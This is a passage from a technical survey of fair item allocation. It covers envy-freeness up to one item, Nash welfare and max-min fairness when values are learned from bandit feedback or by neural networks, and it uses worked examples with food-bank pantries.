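After a million crates, the sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 1,414. Under EF1, each pantry's envy is at most 2, so the sum is at most 4. The sum exceeds 4 almost half the time, so every rule violates EF1 at least that often. About 8% of the time the sum exceeds 2,000, and at least one pantry then envies the other by more than 1,000. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed values. At any time τ, someone's envy exceeds $\sqrt{\tau}$ with probability at least 1/16, whatever the rule and even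 if the averages are known.

The allocator can't see the values before it has to assign each crate. If it could, it would give each crate that only one pantry can use to that pantry and toss a coin for the rest. Each pantry would then get 0.75 per crate on average and value the other's share at 0.25 per crate, so after a million crates it would value its own share about 500,000 more than the other's.

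Envy can't grow much faster than $\sqrt{T}$ either, provided every lottery is envy-free in expectation. Each step then changes Ana's envy of Ben by an amount that is never very large and averages zero or less, so the ups and downs mostly cancel out, as in the random walks that give vanishing envy when values are visible. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for bounded values, envy almost certainly stays below $\sqrt{T}\log T$ at every step, or about 14,000 for a million items.

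Slack can remove this envy. In the fruit and rice example, Ben gets all the fruit and 7.4% of the rice after the exploration phase. He prefers his share to Ana's by an average of 0.074 per delivery, so after the remaining 990,000 deliveries he should be ahead by about 73,000. Random variation, including what is left over from exploration, has a standard deviation of about 1,400. Ana's lead is larger than Ben's. At the end, almost certainly neither envies the other, so the allocation is also EF1.

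The slack in this example exists because the algorithm allows for error in its estimates, and it would disappear only if Ben's true averages were at the edge of the intervals. It shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, but the resulting lead grows as $T^{2/3}$, faster than the random variation. Procaccia and colleagues don't prove that their algorithm produces such a lead, and it can't always do so. If Ana and Ben have the same relative tastes, there is no slack, and the envy between them remains of the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Even with slack, the allocation is often not EF1 during exploration, when the allocator is still tossing coins.

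EF1 can also be maintained after every item if each crate is worth the same to everyone. For this case, Yang and colleagues state a rule that gives each new crate to the agent with the least valuable bundle, which requires knowing only the values of crates already allocated. Bandit feedback suffices because the recipient's value for a crate is also everyone else's. It isn't enough for the agents to have the same average values, as the example with crates worth 2 or nothing shows.

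There is another exception when there are only two types and an agent's value never varies within a type. Elkind and colleagues' rule hands out the two types in opposite orders, without using the agents' values. But it gives Ana and Ben half of each type, which loses 0.25 per delivery, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

### Worst-case sequences and the state of research in 2026

Without assumptions about how items arrive, bandit feedback can only make fair allocation harder. An allocator who sees every agent's value when an item arrives can ignore those values until the item is handed out, then look only at the recipient's. Any guarantee possible under bandit feedback is therefore also possible when values are visible, and any impossibility result for visible values also holds under bandit feedback.

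This includes the proof by Neoh and colleagues that deterministic rules can't guarantee any fraction of EF1, and Chen and Long's limit on what randomized rules can do. The exponentially small probabilities that Cohen and colleagues found for large groups apply even if every value is one of four positive numbers and the allocator knows how many items will come. So limiting items to a few possible values doesn't help if an adversary chooses the sequence. Procaccia and colleagues avoid these obstacles by assuming that the types arrive at random.

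As of early December 2026, no published method appears to achieve EF1 in the bundles agents receive when their tastes differ, items arrive one at a time and are allocated permanently, and the allocator has only bandit feedback. The calculation with crates worth 2 or nothing implies that such a method would need a further assumption, such as enough slack between the agents.

The closest results from 2026 relax one of the other conditions. Liu and colleagues' method of learning from complaints reaches EF1, but it lets the allocator divide the same items again in every round. Li and colleagues' method for noisy answers needs all the items to be present from the start and relies on a gap, which serves the same purpose as slack in the online model.

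### Envy between early and late

Exploration can cause envy even among people with identical tastes. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies systems such as navigation apps, where the first drivers of the morning try out the routes and later drivers benefit from what the app has learned. In the paper's model, the same people use the system in every round, one after another. An option's value changes from round to round but is the same for everyone within a round. Several people can use the same option, so the model doesn't involve dividing items.

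Suppose there are two people and two options, and each option's value in each round is a random number between 0 and 1. The system gives the first person option 1. If it turns out to be worth at least ½, the second person gets it too, and otherwise the second person gets option 2. The first person's expected value is ½. The second person gets an option worth ¾ on average half the time and one worth ½ on average the other half, so their expected value is ⅝.

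Going second is therefore worth ⅛ more per round. If the same person always goes first, they fall behind by about 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. If the order is random, the advantage evens out on average, and the gap after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 29. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that envy grows in proportion to T if an adversary chooses the order, and typically as $\sqrt{T}$ if the order is random. In larger groups, envy grows more slowly when the system tries a few options and then gives everyone else the best one, because most people arrive after the exploration and get the same value.

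The system can do much better if it can influence who goes first, for example by sending notifications. If the person who is ahead goes first with probability (1 + δ)/2 instead of ½, any gap larger than 1 in the example shrinks by at least δ/8 per round on average. If people who arrive later in a round expect to do at least as well as those who arrive earlier, the expected envy among N people stays below a constant times N/δ, however many rounds there are. In the two-person example, the gap typically stays below about 2 when the person who is ahead has a 60% chance of going first.

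A food bank could try something similar by sending unfamiliar products to the pantries that have done best so far, although the theorem doesn't cover items that only one pantry can have. Another approach is to explore less. For options with uniformly distributed values, Ben-Porat and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps envy below any chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it achieves almost half the extra value that exploration can add.

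## Building fairness into the learner's objective or its design

Procaccia and colleagues treat fairness as a constraint that every lottery must meet. An allocator can instead build fairness into the objective, or use a system that can only produce fair allocations. Learning is easier when fairness is in the objective than when it is a constraint, but the guarantees about envy are weaker.

### Learning to maximize Nash welfare

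Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback*, consider the same kind of arrivals, with items of m types appearing at random and bandit feedback on their values, but their allocator tries to maximize Nash welfare. Their method starts from a rule called pacing, which works when the values are known and resembles an auction in which nobody really pays:

1. For each agent, the allocator keeps the average value received per item so far, counting items that went to others as zero. The agent's multiplier is 1 divided by this average, within fixed limits that stop it from swinging wildly early on.
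2. When an item arrives, the allocator multiplies each agent's value for it by that agent's multiplier. The result is the agent's bid.
3. The allocator gives the item to the highest bidder and updates the averages.

Giving an item worth v to an agent whose total is U raises that total by a factor of 1 + v/U, so giving it to the highest bidder increases the product of all agents' totals the most. The underlying optimization method, dual averaging, adjusts the multipliers gradually instead of solving for everyone's shares.

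In the example with two pantries, fruit is worth 1 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben, and rice is worth 0.2 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. Maximum Nash welfare gives Ana five sixths of the fruit and Ben everything else, so she averages 0.417 per delivery and he averages 0.25. Their multipliers are then 2.4 and 4. Both bid 2.4 for a crate of fruit, while for rice Ana bids 0.48 and Ben bids 1.6. Pacing therefore gives Ben all the rice and each crate of fruit to whoever has fallen slightly behind, which produces the five-sixths split without anyone calculating it.

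If the values are unknown, the allocator can assign the first items at random, then run pacing with the resulting estimates held fixed. Yamada and colleagues prove that the regret in Nash welfare is then at most of the order of $(nm)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Alternatively, the allocator can run pacing from the start with the upper ends of the confidence intervals, so that agents with uncertain values bid high and receive items that help the allocator learn those values. This is harder to analyse, because the convergence proof for pacing needs fixed estimates. Yamada and colleagues therefore prove their bound for a variant that restarts pacing whenever the number of items of one type that an agent has received reaches a power of two. The variant's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate, but the version without restarts works clearly better in practice.

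The best possible rate under an envy-freeness constraint was $T^{2/3}$. Nash welfare is easier because, near its maximum, what one agent gains almost offsets what the other loses, so small errors hardly change the product of their values. In the earlier example, fruit and rice are worth 2 and 3 to Ana, fruit is worth 1 to Ben, and rice is worth either 1 or 1.01 to him. An allocator who had to rule out envy might waste about 5,000 over a million deliveries by giving Ben some rice in case he values it at 1.01. An allocator who maximizes Nash welfare can give Ana all the rice. If Ben's value turns out to be 1.01, the loss is only about 11, although Ben would envy Ana by 5,000.

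### From EF1 to vanishing envy

An allocation that exactly maximizes Nash welfare is EF1, but a learner only approximates the maximum, and a near-maximal allocation can be far from EF1. Suppose a million items are each worth 1 to both Ana and Ben. An equal split gives each of them 500,000. If Ana gets 530,000 and Ben 470,000, the geometric mean falls only to about 499,100. The regret is about 900, less than $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$, yet Ben envies Ana by 60,000.

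Yamada and colleagues prove bounds on regret, not envy, but a bound on envy follows from an argument with prices. If the items were divisible, they could be priced so that together they cost 1, each agent's share in the best allocation costs 1/n, and no other bundle costing 1/n is worth more to that agent. If agent i values their share at u, a bundle that costs c is therefore worth at most ncu to them.

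Now suppose every agent gets at least a fraction 1 − η of their value in the best allocation. Each then holds items costing at least (1 − η)/n, which leaves at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(n-1)\,\eta}{n}$$

for any one bundle. Agent i values that bundle at no more than (1 + (n − 1)η)u and their own at no less than (1 − η)u, so the envy is at most nηu. In the example, η is 6%, and the limit is 12% of 500,000, exactly the 60,000 that Ben feels.

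For a fixed number of agents, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows η to be of order $T^{-1/4}$, because small inequalities change the product only in proportion to their square. Total envy can then grow as fast as $T^{3/4}$. Envy per item still vanishes, but the envy-free lotteries of Procaccia and colleagues kept total envy below $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Under bandit feedback, no objective can guarantee EF1, since every rule fails on the example with crates worth 2 or nothing.

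In simulations with ten agents, Yamada and colleagues used random values, people's ratings of 50 jokes, and what people said they would pay for 50 household items. A standard bandit method that maximizes total value had more regret than random assignment, because it left some agents with very little. Pacing without exploration did better at first but worse than both learning versions in the long run. Without exploration, an agent whose first item of some type happens to be worth 0 bids nothing for that type and may never get another one. The simulations measured Nash welfare but not envy.

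### Raising the lowest total

*Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (Harada, Ito and Sumita, 2025) studies a company that rents out clothes, watches or cars, collects them at the end of each period and then decides who gets what next. The company wants the worst-off customer's total value after T rounds to be as high as possible. Maximizing the worst-off customer's value in each round separately does not ensure this. Suppose two customers each get one item per round, and one item is good and the other poor. The worst-off customer's value in a round is the same whoever gets the good item, but the customers' totals even out only if they take turns with it.

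The algorithm gives each item to the agent with the highest optimistic estimate of its value, after discounting for how much that agent already has. It multiplies each agent's estimate by $(1-\varepsilon)^{U/m}$, where U is the agent's estimated total value so far and m is the number of items per round. With three items and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.09. If Ana's estimated total is 30 higher than Ben's, she gets an item only if her estimate for it is more than 2.6 times his.

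When T is large, the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and Harada and colleagues prove that it can't grow more slowly. The result is purely theoretical and doesn't cover envy. The algorithm even starts by giving each agent all the items for one round.

Perfect learning would not lead to EF1 either. Suppose 1,100 items are each worth 0.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The best outcome for the worst-off agent gives Ana 1,000 items and Ben 100, so each gets a total value of 100. Ben values Ana's items at 1,000 and envies her by 900, and this envy grows in proportion to the number of items. Maximizing Nash welfare would instead give them 550 items each.

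### Many items with few copies

Estimating an average for every pair of agent and type requires seeing each type many times. A food delivery platform that recommends restaurants (the agents) to customers (the items) can't do this, because each customer orders only a few times. In *Keep Everyone Happy*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the value of a pairing depends on known features of both sides, such as a customer's tastes and a restaurant's menu. In the simplest case, the value is a weighted sum of the features, and the allocator only has to learn the weights. With 10,000 customers and ten restaurants, this replaces 100,000 unknown averages with perhaps 20 unknown weights, and every order helps to estimate all of them.

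The allocator chooses the recipient who maximizes a fairness score based on the agents' totals so far. The main score is a weighted sum of the totals, ranked from lowest to highest, with weights 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0, only the worst-off agent counts, and if ρ = 1, the score is the total value. Suppose Ana has 10 and Ben has 6, and the next item is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben. With ρ = 0.85, giving it to Ana scores 6 + 0.85 × 13 = 17.05 and giving it to Ben scores 8 + 0.85 × 10 = 16.5, so Ana gets it. With ρ = 0.5, the scores are 12.5 and 13, so Ben gets it.

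Verma and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, but they measure regret by comparing each choice with the best choice given the totals at that moment. If early mistakes leave Ben far behind, later steps add no regret as long as each is the best next move from there. This guarantee is weaker than one that compares the learner with the best plan for the whole run.

In Verma and colleagues' simulations with ten agents and up to 10,000 items, their methods had less regret than random assignment or a rule that usually follows its current estimates. Raising ρ increased both the total value and the inequality between agents. They measured fairness by that inequality and by the worst-off agent's share of the total, so their results don't establish EF1, even if the allocator uses Nash welfare as the score, which their theory also allows.

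### Minimizing envy with few answers

Collecting feedback from everyone who receives something may be impractical. In *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations* (Bhattacharya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the allocator divides the items again in every period but gets feedback from only one or two agents each time, so it has to choose whom to ask.

Suppose two people should get the best two of three items, and the allocator may ask about only one item per period. Asking about the item with the second-highest upper confidence bound can fail, because the allocator may keep asking about the best and worst items while the middle one's bound stays highest for lack of testing. Bhattacharya and colleagues instead allocate the two items with the highest upper bounds and ask about whichever has the lower lower bound. A neglected item has a wide interval and therefore a low lower bound,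 so the allocator eventually asks about it. When the best allocations are clearly better than the rest, regret for the worst-off agent's value grows only as log T.

Envy involves two bundles, so for this goal the allocator hears from two agents per period. The largest possible envy is the highest plausible value of the other agent's bundle minus the lowest plausible value of one's own. The smallest possible envy does the reverse, and is zero if the result is negative. If Ana values her own bundle at between 4 and 6 and Ben's at between 5 and 8, her envy is between 0 and 4. In the main model, each item has one quality that is the same for everyone, so Ben's report on his items also helps to estimate Ana's envy. This avoids the main difficulty of bandit feedback, which is that the allocator does not observe how Ana values Ben's items. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that regret is sub-linear,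 so the largest envy approaches, on average, the lowest level that any allocation can achieve.

Minimizing the maximum envy doesn't guarantee EF1 either. Suppose Ana and Carl want only a house, which each values at 100, and Ben wants only three lamps, which he values at 1 each. Whichever of Ana and Carl doesn't get the house has an envy of 100. Giving all three lamps to the owner of the house doesn't increase that maximum, but Ben then has nothing, and his envy is still 2 after one lamp is removed. The objective must also require that every item is given to somebody, because there is no envy if nobody gets anything.

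### A network with a penalty for envy

The other way to use learning is to train a neural network on many division problems and then let it solve new ones. People report all their values in advance, and the network learns how to allocate the items.

*EEF1-NN* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2021) uses a neural network that aims to find the EF1 allocation with the highest total value, which is an NP-hard problem. The network takes a table of values with a row for each agent and a column for each item, and processes it like an image, with small filters that slide over the table. This lets one network handle tables of different sizes. For each item, it outputs a probability for each agent.

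Apart from scaling, the training loss is the average envy per agent, multiplied by λ, minus the total value. The final version penalizes all envy, not just violations of EF1, despite the network's name. With ten agents and 20 items, a single network trained with an EF1 penalty found EF1 allocations in 15% of cases, compared with 34% for one trained with the plain envy penalty.

A network trained with a smooth envy penalty can remove all envy by giving every agent an equal fraction of every item. Mishra and colleagues counter this by exaggerating differences between the network's scores. If two agents score 1 and 0.98 for an item, the ordinary conversion to probabilities gives them 50.5% and 49.5%, while theirs gives 88% and 12%. Exaggerating even more would assign each item whole to one agent but stop the network from learning. They also train seven networks with values of λ from 0.1 to 2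 and keep the EF1 allocation with the highest total value, if any network finds one.

They then looked for the number of goods beyond which a method is EF1 in at least 99% of cases and also achieves at least 99% of the highest possible total value. The values in these tests were random and uniform:

| Agents | Network | Round robin | Each good to whoever values it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 159 | 380 |
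| 10 | 70 | 196 | 610 |
| 14 | 134 | 228 | 940 |

The network is useful between the extremes of round robin, which is always EF1 but slow to become efficient, and the last rule, which is always efficient but slow to become fair. But it has no guarantee for any particular case, and these results come from the kinds of random values it trained on.

### Learning only the picking order

Round robin is EF1 whatever the order of the agents, so a network that controls only the order can't break EF1. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network*, use this to imitate an expert whose rule nobody has written down. They train the network on examples of the expert's allocations, and it learns the order that brings round robin closest to those examples.

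The network condenses each agent's row of values into a few numbers, turns these into one score per agent and sorts the agents by score. During training, agents take most of their favourite item and small fractions of others, so that the outcome changes smoothly with the scores. If they picked only whole items, it would be hard to tell which small change to the scores would help. Once the network is trained, agents pick whole items. The resulting allocation is EF1 for any settings of the network, including those before training.

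In the experiments, the "expert" gave each good to the agent who valued it most. With 15 or 30 agents and between 5 and 60 goods, the learned order matched the examples better than a fixed order did, and every allocation was EF1. The learned order's advantage was largest when there were fewer goods than agents. It disappears when the number of goods is a multiple of the number of agents, because every agent then gets the same number of goods.

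Maruo and colleagues also trained EEF1-NN on the task, and its allocations violated EF1 in nearly every test. This comparison is harsh on EEF1-NN because the network had only 100 training examples, while Mishra and colleagues used 300,000, and because it was learning to copy a rule that gives almost everything to one agent in this data.

The guarantee limits flexibility. For the laptop, bicycle, lamp and chair, nine allocations are EF1, but round robin with a fixed order can reach only two of them. The better one, with Ben first, has a Nash welfare of 2,250, and the maximum is 2,400. People could also manipulate the picking orders the network learned. These resembled a ranking by average stated value, so someone who doubled all their numbers could expect to pick earlier, although doubling them doesn't change which allocations are EF1.

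### Blocking unsafe steps

PriorityNet, published by Yang and colleagues in September 2026, hands out items one at a time to agents who all have the same additive valuation, and it must keep the allocation EF1 after every item. At each step, a network scores each agent from 11 numbers, including the agent's total, rank and envy. The system then blocks every agent who would break EF1 by receiving the item and gives it to the highest-scoring agent left. The network learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error), with a reward at the end for achieving more Nash welfare than a simple rule does.

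That simple rule gives each item to the agent with the least valuable bundle. With identical values this is always safe, so the block can never rule out everyone. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 3,000 problems with 2 to 20 agents and 5 to 100 items. The table shows the average Nash welfare as a fraction of what a perfectly equal split would give:

| | All items known, largest first | Items in random order |
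|---|---|---|
| PriorityNet | 0.9911 | 0.9701 |
| Least valuable bundle | 0.9911 | 0.9694 |
| Random choice among safe agents | 0.9774 | 0.9608 |

PriorityNet beat the simple rule in 54% of the cases with random order and lost in 36%, but the margins were tiny. Even random choices did well once the block was in place. The same paper explains why so little is left to learn. If no item is worth more than a fifth of an average share, every EF1 allocation between two agents with identical values achieves at least 99.5% of the maximum Nash welfare.

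Blocking can also exclude the best allocation. Suppose two agents agree that five items, in order of arrival, are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The best split gives one agent both 3s and the other all three 2s, so each gets a total value of 6. But after two items, one agent would have both and the other nothing, which violates EF1. Blocking therefore gives each agent one 3, and the best remaining result is 7 and 5.

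When agents' values differ, blocking can leave no agent who can safely receive the next item. In the three-item example where every online rule fails, blocking forces item 2 to go to the agent without item 1, and then no agent can safely receive item 3.

### Penalty, structure and blocking compared

| | Penalty (EEF1-NN) | Structure (neural round robin) | Blocking (PriorityNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
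| Valuations | Additive, goods or chores | Additive, goods | Additive and identical, goods |
| EF1 | Approximated | Guaranteed at the end | Guaranteed after every item |
| How it fails | Accepts envy when total value rises enough | Can't reach most EF1 allocations | Has no safe step if values differ |

Even a network that minimized the penalized loss perfectly could break EF1. Suppose Ana values two items at 10 each and Ben values them at 1 each. EF1 requires giving each of them one item, for a total value of 11. Giving both to Ana raises the total to 20, but Ben then envies her by 2, an average of 1 per agent. The network would therefore break EF1 unless the penalty weight λ were above 9, and Mishra and colleagues used values up to 2.

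An allocator who has all the values can catch such failures, because checking EF1 takes almost no time, and can then switch to round robin. FairFormer (Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach for agents with different additive values, repairing violations after its network proposes an allocation.

Neither remedy works for items that people have already taken away, so an online system needs a safe step at every arrival. Bandit feedback makes this harder because, even when everyone has the same values, the allocator learns an item's value only after giving it to someone. Generally, the only recipient certain to be safe is the one with the least valuable bundle, so the block would leave the network no choice of recipient.
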